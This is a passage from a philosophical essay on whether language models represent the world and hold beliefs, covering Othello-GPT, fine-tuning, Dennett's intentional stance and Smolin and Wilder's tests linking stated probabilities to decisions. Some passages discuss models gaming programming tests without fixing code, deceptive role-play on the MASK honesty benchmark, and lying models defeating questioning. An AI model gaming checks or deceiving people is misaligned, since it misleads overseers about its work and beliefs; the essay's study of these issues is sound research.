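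Harnad responded to this kind of argument in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). A correspondent had compared language models to blind people, who learn about the visible world from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answered that indirect grounding through other people's words presupposes direct grounding. A blind person who hears about a rainbow already knows rain by touch and sound, but a text-only model has nothing comparable. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that complete dependence on intermediaries differs substantially from the biological case.

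Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises another difficulty. A state that responds to the word "coconut" carries information about coconuts only if the word tends to occur when coconuts are present, yet people constantly write about absent, past and fictional things. This is a serious problem for a state that is supposed to detect a nearby coconut. It is less serious for a state that is supposed to represent general facts about coconuts, because text can carry information about what coconuts are like even if the writer had none nearby.

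Grindrod thinks these indirect links are not really different from many of our own. He finds the selection condition harder to apply, since it requires training to have kept a state because it carries information about things in the world, and not just because it helps predict words.

### What pre-training rewards

The board game Othello is a useful test case. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own turns them to her own colour. The game begins with four discs in the centre, including a white one on D4. If Black opens at D3, she traps that disc and turns it black. A transcript of the game records the move as "D3" and does not mention D4, but White may reply at C3 only if D4 is black.

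Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such transcripts, without telling it about the board or the rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that it developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty or belongs to the player about to move or the opponent. When researchers altered the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. In the example, making D4 white would rule out C3 as White's reply and make D2 legal.

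Pre-training rewarded the network only for giving a high probability to the next recorded move. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can still select an internal state because it tracks the board. To predict the next move, a network could memorise sequences of moves or work out the position they have produced. There are more than 24 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, but a position can be described by one of three values for each of 64 squares. Tracking the position takes far fewer weights, so there is reason to expect training to favour it. On this account, training kept the D4 state because it carried information about D4, and the state misrepresents the board if it registers white when the disc on D4 is black.

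The efficiency argument shows that tracking the position would be a good way to predict moves, but not that training leads a model to do this. The experiments on Othello-GPT are evidence that it did in this case. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited domains, because Othello has fixed pieces and strict rules, whereas most writing has neither.

### What preference fine-tuning rewards

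Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers. Suppose a chatbot has learned to track Othello positions, and its developers show it a game transcript and ask who holds D4. It produces two answers, "Black" and "White". The developers have told their raters to prefer accurate answers, so the raters rank "Black" higher. Training then makes answers like this more probable and strengthens the internal states that help produce them.

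This time the reward depended on more than which words usually follow which, because the raters preferred "Black" on the grounds that the disc was black. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that states which help a model give true answers survive fine-tuning because of the information they carry about the world, as the second condition requires. The model can still make frequent mistakes, just as a beaver's slap can mean danger despite many false alarms. If the chatbot later answers "White", a state whose function is to track D4 may have failed to do so.

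Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt can give a state a temporary function. In one experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use to display them, then asked for the codes of other colours. It did well, although its weights had not changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work suggesting that a network can do something like learning while it processes a prompt. But nothing from that process lasts beyond the conversation, and it is debatable whether computing a state once counts as selecting it.

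None of this would show that a model has beliefs. Neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same could be true of a language model's internal states.

### Whether training selects for facts or for what people say

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies the same kind of theory but reaches a different result. It concludes that internal states represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotators' judgements. If so, the model represents what people write and believe about the world, but not the world itself.

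Othello-GPT is some evidence against the first part of this conclusion. A list of which moves tend to follow which would not explain why altering one square changes the predictions to suit a different board. *MetaOthello* (2026) strengthens the evidence by training transformers on several games that share a board. Probes (simple tools for reading a network's activations) trained on one game could be used to alter the board state in another almost as effectively as probes trained on that second game. Games with different rules have different patterns of moves, so a state that encoded only one game's patterns would be unlikely to transfer so well.

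But an Othello position is unusual because the list of moves determines it completely. A program can generate a million transcripts without a physical board. Someone who thinks that models represent only text can therefore say that the D4 state represents a complicated property of the transcript. No amount of text determines a kettle's temperature in this way, so success with Othello is weak evidence that a model can represent that temperature.

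The second part of the paper's conclusion is harder to answer. Suppose all five documents about Hester Quayle give her birthplace as Peel, but an undiscovered letter shows that she was born in Ramsey. Pre-training rewards the model for "Peel". A conscientious rater looks her up in the museum catalogue and also rewards "Peel". Neither stage of training favoured a state for carrying information about her actual birthplace. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the general point that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

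A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that functions belong to general ways of producing states rather than to individual states. Raters usually know or can look up where people were born, so training strengthened whatever helped the model give correct birthplaces. "Peel" would then be an error by a mechanism whose function is to get birthplaces right. Teleosemantics explains animals' mistakes in the same way.

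The reward matches the rater's opinion even better than it matches the facts, because she rewards only answers she thinks are true, whether or not they are. If we follow Millikan and ask what the later layers of the network needed from the state to succeed, the answer seems to be "whatever a rater would accept". Someone who thinks the state represents the facts can reply that the rater accepted most answers because they were true. How convincing this is depends on how the raters judged the answers. If they checked a catalogue or replayed the moves on a board, the facts helped to explain their rankings, but if they relied on memory, their beliefs may be a better candidate for what the model's states represent.

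An internal state that represents what a typical rater would accept could make a chatbot say "Hester Quayle was born in Peel" without representing that she was born there. An observer who took the sentence to express a belief about Quayle would be wrong about what the state represents, even though it does represent something.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system may understand something, and be competent at dealing with it, without having states directed at the world. It does not conclude that models are incapable of understanding. The dispute over what training selects for will matter less to someone who accepts this argument.

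### Whether the model's connection to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu objects that a language model is connected to the world only through the people who rate its text. He agrees that training involves real selection but questions what it selects against. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the creature that represents the fly also suffers from the error. In training, a rater instead compares a piece of text with her own beliefs and gives a judgement, which reaches the model only as a number. The model therefore learns to produce text that satisfies her.

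His objection combines two complaints, one about whose success matters and one about what the model is in contact with. The first would also rule out cases in which training does give a state content. A dog trained to find explosives, for example, gains nothing from finding them except the ball its handler gives it as a reward, and the handler decides when it has succeeded. But training gave one of the dog's states control over its behaviour because that state indicated explosives, so the state meets Dretske's requirement. A reward chosen by somebody else can therefore give a state content.

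The dog does smell the explosives, however, and Cojocariu's second complaint is that a language model has no such contact. A frog's detector stops firing when the fly is taken away, but a model's weights don't change when a fire is put out, because fires affected those weights only through texts people wrote long ago. He imagines settlers taking a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers' use of "outside" changes as they get used to living beside a lethal vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

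Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer with their distinction between how a state came to have content and whether it has any. A thought can depend on other people for its connection to uranium without having content only because someone interprets it that way. The Mars example also fits their view better than Cojocariu suggests. "Go outside for fresh air" is bad advice on Mars because it is about the air outside, and the model's picture of that air is out of date. Similarly, an astronomer who has not heard that a star has exploded still has beliefs about that star, even though the explosion did not change them.

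But their answer works best for people who already have other contentful states, as Harnad's reply suggests. Cojocariu has a different theory of what connects a mind to things. On this theory, a child's mind is connected to cats because she encounters them before she learns the word "cat", and no training on words can replace those encounters. Coelho Mollo and Millière can object that their schema does not require such encounters. Cojocariu can reply that philosophers developed the schema for animals, which always have such encounters, so they never had to mention the requirement.

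### Structural correspondence without a selection history

Another family of theories makes content depend on resemblance. According to these theories, a set of internal states can represent a set of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things. More exactly, there must be a mapping *m* from internal states to things such that, for any two states *a* and *b*:

*a* stands in relation R to *b* if and only if *m*(*a*) stands in relation S to *m*(*b*)

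The two relations can be of different kinds. Each place cell in a rat's brain is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so patterns of joint activity correspond to distances on the ground.

Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. Williams describes a study of BERT and two related models in which words for similar colours produced similar activations. The match with a standard map of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant. In another study, researchers could read approximate dates and locations from a model's activations, and historical events were arranged in chronological order along one direction in the activation space.

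*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that this kind of finding, together with evidence that activations carry information about the world, strongly supports the view that language models represent the world. Williams is more cautious because correspondences are so easy to find. If we can choose any relation among 64 grains of sand, we can make them correspond to the squares of an Othello board. He therefore also requires, as many defenders of these theories do, that the system use the correspondence and that this use explain its success at some task. A rat's place cells qualify if the rat uses them to find a short route and succeeds because the relations among the cells match those among places on the ground.

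Williams identifies two ways a correspondence in a language model might fail this requirement. The correspondence might be a coincidence that plays no part in the model's performance, or the model's states might correspond to colours only because they correspond to something else that is arranged like colours. Writers use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts, so a model that had learned only about contexts might still have a rough map of colour. If the model's task is to continue text, the match with contexts may explain its success without reference to colour.

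Williams calls this the text-boundedness challenge and thinks it can be met in principle. He considers it a live empirical possibility that text-only models represent things outside language. To establish this, researchers would have to show that a model succeeds at some task because its states match the colours themselves. Cojocariu thinks no such match could be enough, because a computer-generated picture of a cat may be indistinguishable from a photograph yet depict no actual cat. The example works against the view that resemblance is enough, but Williams also rejects that view. He requires the match to explain the model's success at a task, and a picture does not use its own structure to do anything.

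If a state's content depends on how it is used, the state can have content without a selection history. The trained model file and its chance duplicate would have the same contents, since both would use the same structures in the same way. But such a theory must explain what makes something a task and what counts as success. For a rat, this may depend on what it has evolved or learned to do, and for a chatbot, on what its developers trained it to do. If so, history still helps determine content, though less directly than on Dretske's or Millikan's account.

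### Whether checkable results change the verdict

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results reduces the raters' role. Suppose developers have the chatbot play Othello against a program that enforces the rules, rewarding wins and penalising illegal moves. Whether White can play at C3 depends on whether D4 is black, and nobody's opinion about D4 affects the reward. If pre-training has already produced a state that indicates who holds D4, this training can strengthen that state's control over the chatbot's moves because of what it indicates, which is very close to Dretske's account of the jay.

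The objection that fine-tuning selects for human beliefs is much weaker for tasks like this, and for program repair when the reward depends on whether the repaired program runs. Cojocariu's complaint about contact is also weaker for program repair, because the agent reads an error message that the program has just produced, and the message changes when the agent changes the program. He could still object that the agent, unlike a frog, has no needs of its own. No kind of reward would answer that objection, but the schema does not require a system to have needs.

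The result still depends on what the checker checks. If a person wrote down the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, training rewards the model for matching it. In programming, developers often run a set of tests, and a model that recognises the tests can return the expected results without repairing the program. This earns the same reward as repairing it, so training might keep a state because it carries information about the tests and not about whether the program works. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for something like this when they suggest that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents, which track what matters for prediction or reward without matching human concepts.

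A body or new instruments would not add content to a model's internal states unless the model was also trained with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate system controls the movements. The developers did not adjust the language model based on the results of those movements, so its states gained no new content from the robot's body. More recent vision-language-action models learn from images, instructions and movements together, and their training favours internal states that help them act successfully. As with SayCan, a chatbot connected to a kitchen thermometer only after training may report that a kettle is hot, but training has not selected any of its states for tracking a kettle's temperature through that thermometer. It could acquire such a state if developers trained it to keep water at a set temperature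 and rewarded it according to the water's temperature.

The benefit is therefore limited to what the rewards depended on. Training a model this way on games and programs strengthens the case that it has states about board positions and files, but its states about Hester Quayle's birthplace still depend on what people wrote and what raters accepted.

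## Inferring beliefs from patterns of output

Interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs and desires best predict a system's actions, so they can decide whether a chatbot has beliefs without knowing what its training selected for. Davidson, who was an interpretationist, also required a history of interaction, but Dennett did not.

Dennett's method of prediction is the intentional stance. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes instructions that Dennett gave in 1987, which come to four steps:

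1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that she boiled the kettle five minutes ago. A rational assistant ought then to believe that the kettle is hot, and its purpose is to help her, so we can predict that it will tell her to wait if she asks whether her son can wash the kettle now. If predictions like this keep succeeding, Dennett would say that the assistant believes the kettle is hot. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, he wrote that any system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He considered beliefs more than convenient fictions. As Shevlin explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026),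 Dennett thought this method of prediction works because it picks out real patterns, which we would miss if we described the world without beliefs and desires.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a stricter definition from Goldstein and Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Under this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it has them and is rational. A trained model file and an identical file produced by chance would therefore have the same beliefs, because the same predictions work for both. The definition does not specify how good the predictions have to be.

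### Why one output is not enough

A belief predicts an action only together with a desire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets us predict the third. Someone who reads a chatbot's sentence "The kettle is still hot" knows only the action. The chatbot might believe that the kettle is hot and aim to inform the user. It might believe that the kettle is cold and aim to keep a child away from it, or have no view about the kettle and aim to continue a story. Each combination predicts the same sentence, so the sentence is not evidence for one over the others.

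More outputs can distinguish between these explanations. If the chatbot aims to keep the child away, it should answer differently when the user says that the child is asleep. If it is continuing a story, it should not object when she changes the plot so that the kettle is cold. *AI Wellbeing* notes that interpretationists and many dispositionalists agree on this point, since both base attributions on how a system is disposed to act across a range of circumstances.

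Another reason to collect many outputs is that chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so one reply may be unrepresentative. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, recommend asking a model the same test question several times and rephrasing it, much as psychologists give one question to many people.

Even a long record of behaviour may not determine exactly what a system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. An interpretationist can accept some such vagueness in a chatbot's beliefs because people's beliefs have it too.

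### A test with one hidden number

Dennett's instructions rely on the interpreter's judgement about what a rational agent would believe and do. Smolin and Wilder, an economist and a machine-learning researcher, replaced much of that judgement with statistics. They gave language models cases, each with an unknown yes-or-no fact, and asked about each case in 16 ways. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief that the fact holds. If a model acts as though it has such a belief, an observer should be able to estimate *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

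They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US national health survey, including age, weight and medical history, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads part of a game between leading language models, as one of the innocent players saw it, and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
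- **Social-science experiments.** The model reads what participants saw in two versions of a survey experiment and judges which version produced the higher average response.

Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the fact was. One asked for a number, one for a choice between five ranges of probability, and one for a verdict from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decisions in three forms each: an instruction to act above a stated probability, a bet, and a comparison of how bad two mistakes would be.

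The three forms are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. Suppose a bet pays *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the average gain is *rp* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when

*p* > 1/(*r* + 1)

A bet that wins two points is therefore worth taking if the probability is above one third. The same threshold applies to screening if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder used rewards of 19, 9, 4 and 2 points, which correspond to thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

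These prompts give the model a goal, so an interpreter does not have to guess what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* identifies this guess as a major obstacle. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, if any. The test avoids this obstacle, but it does not show what the models want when nobody gives them a goal.

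### From degree of belief to decision

A rule has to connect *z* with each decision. In the version that takes account of the threshold in the prompt, the rule is

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

Here *a* = 1 means that the model acts, for example by recommending screening, and τ is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. The logit of a probability *p* is its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The number α measures a general tendency to act or not, and β, if positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on whether *z* is above the threshold.

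If α = 0, β = 3 and *z* = 0.4, the difference between the two logits is about 0.29 at a threshold of one third. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70, so the model will probably act. At a threshold of 0.6, which is higher than any that Smolin and Wilder tested, the difference is about −0.81 and the probability falls to about 0.08. The belief is the same in both cases, but the model is much less likely to act in the second because the instruction has changed. A larger β would bring the probabilities closer to 1 and 0. With β = 10, for example, the model would act about 95% of the time at the lower threshold.

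The test would show nothing if any rule were allowed, because a single number can encode any set of answers. Suppose a model recommends screening in the first, third and fourth of its 13 decisions about a patient. We could set *z* to 0.1011000000000 and use a rule that reads one digit for each decision. This would reproduce every answer, even inconsistent ones such as recommending screening at a threshold of 20% and refusing it at 5%, but *z* would not be a degree of belief in the ordinary sense.

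Smolin and Wilder therefore require the probability of acting to rise with *z*. If a model's answers imply that Patient A is more likely to be ill than Patient B, the model must be more likely to screen A in every screening decision. The rule with τ is stricter because it also specifies how decisions should change with the threshold. A model that often broke these requirements would be hard to predict, so predicting it accurately is evidence that its answers have the structure that beliefs would give them.

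### How well the number predicts

For the main test, Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate the numbers in the rules, with separate values for each decision. For each remaining case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three likelihood answers. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

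The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow *z* only weakly and noisily, whereas the most capable models came close to acting whenever *z* passed a fixed threshold.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the rule with τ to predict kinds of decision it had not been fitted to. They estimated α and β from two of the three forms of decision and predicted the third, or did the same with the three domains. They also held out a form and a domain together, for example by predicting bets about werewolves from other kinds of decision about patients and experiments. Predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, but for weaker models they were significantly worse than in the main test. Accurate predictions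 would not be expected if a model had merely learned separate habits for bets and for medical decisions.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether their link between belief and decision was too simple. Neither a second hidden number nor more flexible curves noticeably improved the predictions. Another check tested whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that *z* had missed. If a model screened sick patients more often than healthy ones with the same *z*, it would be using something other than the inferred belief. For highly capable models, this leftover information was small, below 5% on their relative measure.

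The results partly answer Keeling and Street's worry that a model's stated confidence may not match any credence it has. For the best models, the single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the other answers together. It was much worse at predicting weaker models' decisions.

Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent decisions, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an instruction with the same threshold. They could still have coherent beliefs, since people who dislike risk also turn down favourable bets. If a model reliably accepts bets only when *z* is above one half, an observer can still predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. The differences between equivalent decisions largely disappeared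 in the strongest models, whose thresholds were close to the ones in their instructions.

### What the number could be measuring

The experiment covers only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that language models also do other tasks, which they leave to future work. They also had to discard cases in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in a readable form. This removed fewer than 1% of cases in any domain for the two GPT-5.6 models, but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

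A model can be wrong and still score highly. A model that thought kidney disease was most common among the young could pass if its stated probabilities and decisions fit that belief. This is appropriate, since people have false beliefs too.

A simple program could pass part of the test, which is more troubling. A spreadsheet could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and medical history and compare it with a threshold the user enters. Its answers about kidney disease would fit the rule almost perfectly. An interpretationist must either accept that the spreadsheet has a few beliefs about patients or require more than accurate prediction in one domain.

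Shevlin discusses the same problem with chess computers, which we can also predict by supposing that they want to win. He replies that their "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model has belief-like states on almost every subject that people write about and can combine them to reach new conclusions. The experiment supports this reply to some extent, because the same models did well on yes-or-no questions about patients, werewolves and surveys. But these are still a small sample of what a person with beliefs can handle.

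### Whose belief is it?

When a chatbot's answers fit a degree of belief, the belief might belong to the model (the weights that every conversation shares), to one conversation, or to a persona that the model adopts in many conversations. An observer needs to know which, because a belief that belongs to one conversation gives her no reason to expect the same answer in another.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to something bound to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He calls these entities quasi-agents and says they have quasi-beliefs. DeVita explains that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we suppose it has the belief, whether or not it has a genuine one.

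Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases in each domain. The initial prompt did not ask for a number. Each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning per case, then gave five separate probability estimates starting from each passage. This produced 750 estimates per model in each domain.

Estimates for the same case were more alike when they followed the same passage, which suggests that the belief depended on the passage as well as on the weights and the case. Typically, about half the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences between the passages. For example, estimates for one patient might cluster around 10% after one passage and around 30% after another, with the same profile and weights.

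In a second experiment, the models answered all 16 prompts after each passage. Smolin and Wilder then used the answers given after one passage to predict those given after another. These predictions usually still had some success, but predictions from answers given after the same passage were generally better, sometimes much better. Beliefs about a case therefore tend to be similar across separate conversations with one model, but some can also develop within a single conversation as the model reasons.

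The weights do not explain all of the similarity between the conversations, because both contained the same patient profile, and a different model might draw similar conclusions from it. The experiment also left out the two GPT-5.6 models, whose answers might depend less on how a particular passage of reasoning went. Still, the experiment shows that an observer who wants to know what a chatbot believes about the user's kettle in a given conversation should collect her evidence there. Evidence from other conversations should be more useful for general facts, such as how long kettles stay hot.

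Shevlin points out that people can acquire a belief quickly and keep it permanently, whereas what a chatbot picks up from a user usually disappears when the conversation ends, or stays with that user's account if the system has a memory. He does not think this rules out chatbots having beliefs, because people also forget many everyday beliefs, such as where they put their glasses.

Researchers could use the same method to compare personas, which the experiment did not do. They could give a model a patient's profile and ask it to answer first as a cautious doctor and then as a cheerful one. If the cautious doctor's answers about likelihood predicted the cheerful doctor's decisions as well as the cheerful doctor's own answers did, there would be no reason to attribute separate beliefs to the two personas. If the predictions failed, the beliefs would seem to belong to the personas, or else the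 model would be acting.

### Role-play as a rival explanation

Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will do from the beliefs and desires he has in the stories, even though he doesn't exist. A chatbot playing a character could likewise give 16 answers that fit together perfectly. In Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf example, the prompt addresses the model as Alex, a player with the role of Doctor. If the model's answers imply that another player is probably a werewolf, that suspicion might belong to Alex in the way that a deduction belongs to Holmes. The kidney prompts don't assign a character, so an explicit role can't explain why the answers to them are coherent. But the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be could itself be a character.

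Shevlin examines the view that language models are only playing roles and that we should interpret them as we interpret fiction. He thinks this view works well when a chatbot says it has a body or emotions. In one of his examples, a copy of Claude running a vending-machine business at Anthropic said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so taking the statement literally would lead to bad predictions. Interpretationists need not take the statement literally either, because they judge a self-report by whether it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

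Shevlin's main objection is that role-play normally requires an actor. We do not think a character on stage is really angry, but we explain the performance by the actor's real intention to make the character seem angry. If neither a chatbot's character nor anything behind it has beliefs, we need another explanation for why our predictions succeed. The model may be combining patterns from what people with beliefs have written. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models and for base models, which drift between voices. He finds it less convincing for current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web, analyse users' pictures and respond to new information.

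This shows that something about the system must explain its coherence, but not that the explanation must be an actor with beliefs. Block's lookup machine would also respond to new information in character, and its programmers' beliefs would explain how. A sceptic can similarly explain a language model's coherence by its training on human writing, although none of the people who produced that writing considered this user's kettle.

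In particular cases, role-play and belief often lead to different predictions that observers can test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports such tests on Google's Gemini models. One prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security incident. When the President asks whether the documents in the agent's care are safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, writing in the style of a novel and describing the agent's posture and gaze. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but the paper questions whether the model believed it was in that situation. When told after MASK prompts to stop role-playing and describe itself, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini.

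The result was different when the researchers simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to give up this claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak, which is an attempt to override a model's instructions. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the first prompt seems to have changed what the model believed about itself. Strict obedience could produce some of the same behaviour, since "You are Qwen" and "Pretend you are Qwen" are different instructions. An observer could test this by looking for consequences that are not stated in the prompt, such as which company the model names when asked where to report a fault in it.

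The same approach works for the kettle. If the chatbot is only continuing a scene, it should answer differently when the user says that the story is over and she is really about to pick up the kettle. If it still warns her, and does so because she boiled the kettle five minutes ago, belief predicts its behaviour better than role-play does. A model that has been told never to break character, or one that is lying, could hide the difference. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that questioning is least reliable when a model is lying, because it will give false answers to the questions too.

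### When every action is a sentence

We often discover what people believe by comparing what they do with what they say. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond probably believes it is not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this comparison is barely possible with a text-only chatbot, because its actions and its assertions are almost the same. If the chatbot contradicts itself, neither statement is as strong evidence of its beliefs as an action would be.

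Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions are limited in what they can show, because nobody screens a patient when a model recommends screening, and a model cannot lose anything when it accepts a bet. The experiment therefore compares what a model writes about probabilities with what it writes about choices. A sceptic could say that the model has learned to keep the two consistent, as they are in a good textbook.

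The comparison is still informative because the answers that Smolin and Wilder predicted were replies to separate prompts, so a model could not match its bet to its stated probability by looking back at what it had written. Their agreement had to come from how the model handled the patient's profile. Whether that is enough for belief depends on how much weight one gives to bodily action and real stakes.

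Agents with tools offer a better comparison between reports and actions. Suppose a programming agent reports that it has fixed a fault on line 52. If it believes this, it should move on to the next task, so further edits to line 52 would cast doubt on its report. Smolin and Wilder's method could in principle use actions like these in place of written decisions, though researchers would have to infer more of the agent's goals.

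Actions also need interpreting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly no longer fooled, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, an agent might move on after every edit out of habit, whether or not the edit worked. To tell, an observer would have to make some of the edits fail and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

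### Predicting a belief and having one

The most basic objection is that a system may behave exactly as if it had a belief without having one. DeVita notes that we can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to find dust, but he thinks this does not describe what is really happening. He worries that ordinary psychological words suggest that a machine has the same kind of states as a living thing. Representationalists make the objection more precise by requiring a certain kind of internal state. As *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes their position, this state must carry information, have content, be able to affect what the system does, and play a certain role in how it works.

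Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Under Goldstein and Lederman's definition, the results come close to directly confirming that the best models have degrees of belief about these cases, if the predictions count as good enough. For a representationalist, the results are evidence that some internal state links the answers, but that state might be nothing like a belief.

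Shevlin suggests that part of this dispute is about what we want to explain. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, so a biologist studying vertebrate vision will treat one kind as essential, while a biologist studying vision in general will not. Similarly, a theory of human belief might include features that no language model has, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, while a theory of belief in intelligent systems generally could leave these out. The general theory might also treat belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into the rest of what they think, and some philosophers classify the delusion as halfway between belief and imagination. A chatbot's states might resemble ordinary beliefs in how they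 respond to evidence but differ in how long they last.

DeVita would prefer not to use any psychological words. He proposes diagrams that trace a query through a store of information to an output, and his counterpart of a belief assigns that output a certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids suggesting that the machine has a human psychology. But to predict whether the machine will recommend screening, we would also need a rule that connects its certainty with its decisions. Adding one would give us something very like Smolin and Wilder's *z*, and the disagreement would be mainly about whether to call it a belief.

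Representationalists hold that belief requires something specific inside the system, so for them the dispute is about more than terminology. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, but they point out that their method specifies the behaviour such a state would have to explain. For a given patient, the state would have to vary with *z* and influence the stated probability, the bet and the decision to screen.

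## When knowledge of training weakens a behavioural result

If an examiner learns that a student with a perfect score practised on the same questions the night before, he has less reason to think she understands the subject, although she may understand it well. His discovery is undercutting evidence, which weakens the support a result gives to a claim without showing that the claim is false. A language model's training history often provides such evidence, because its training text may include many published test questions and their answers.

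### What a pass is worth

How far a pass should change an observer's mind depends on two probabilities: that the model would pass if it had the ability in question, and that it would pass without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

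Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a model has some ability, which is odds of about 0.43. A model with the ability would pass a test with probability 0.9, and one without it would pass by luck with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a pass raises the odds to about 3.9 and the probability to about 0.79.

Now suppose she learns that the questions and answers were in the training data, so the model would pass with probability 0.8 even without the ability. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.125, and the pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 0.3 to only about 0.33. The model's output is the same in both cases. The discovery doesn't count against the ability, since the probability still ends up slightly above 0.3.

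Observers often can't tell whether a model's training data contained the test material. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that direct proof of such contamination is rare because developers usually keep their datasets private. If the observer thinks contamination is as likely as not, she gives a model without the ability a 0.45 chance of passing, and a pass raises her probability that the model has the ability from 0.3 to about 0.46. A hundred more questions from the same published test would not help much, because one contaminated source could explain all the correct answers.

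### False-belief tests

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. This understanding is part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Kosinski (2023) gave such tests to several language models in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. The model must complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag.

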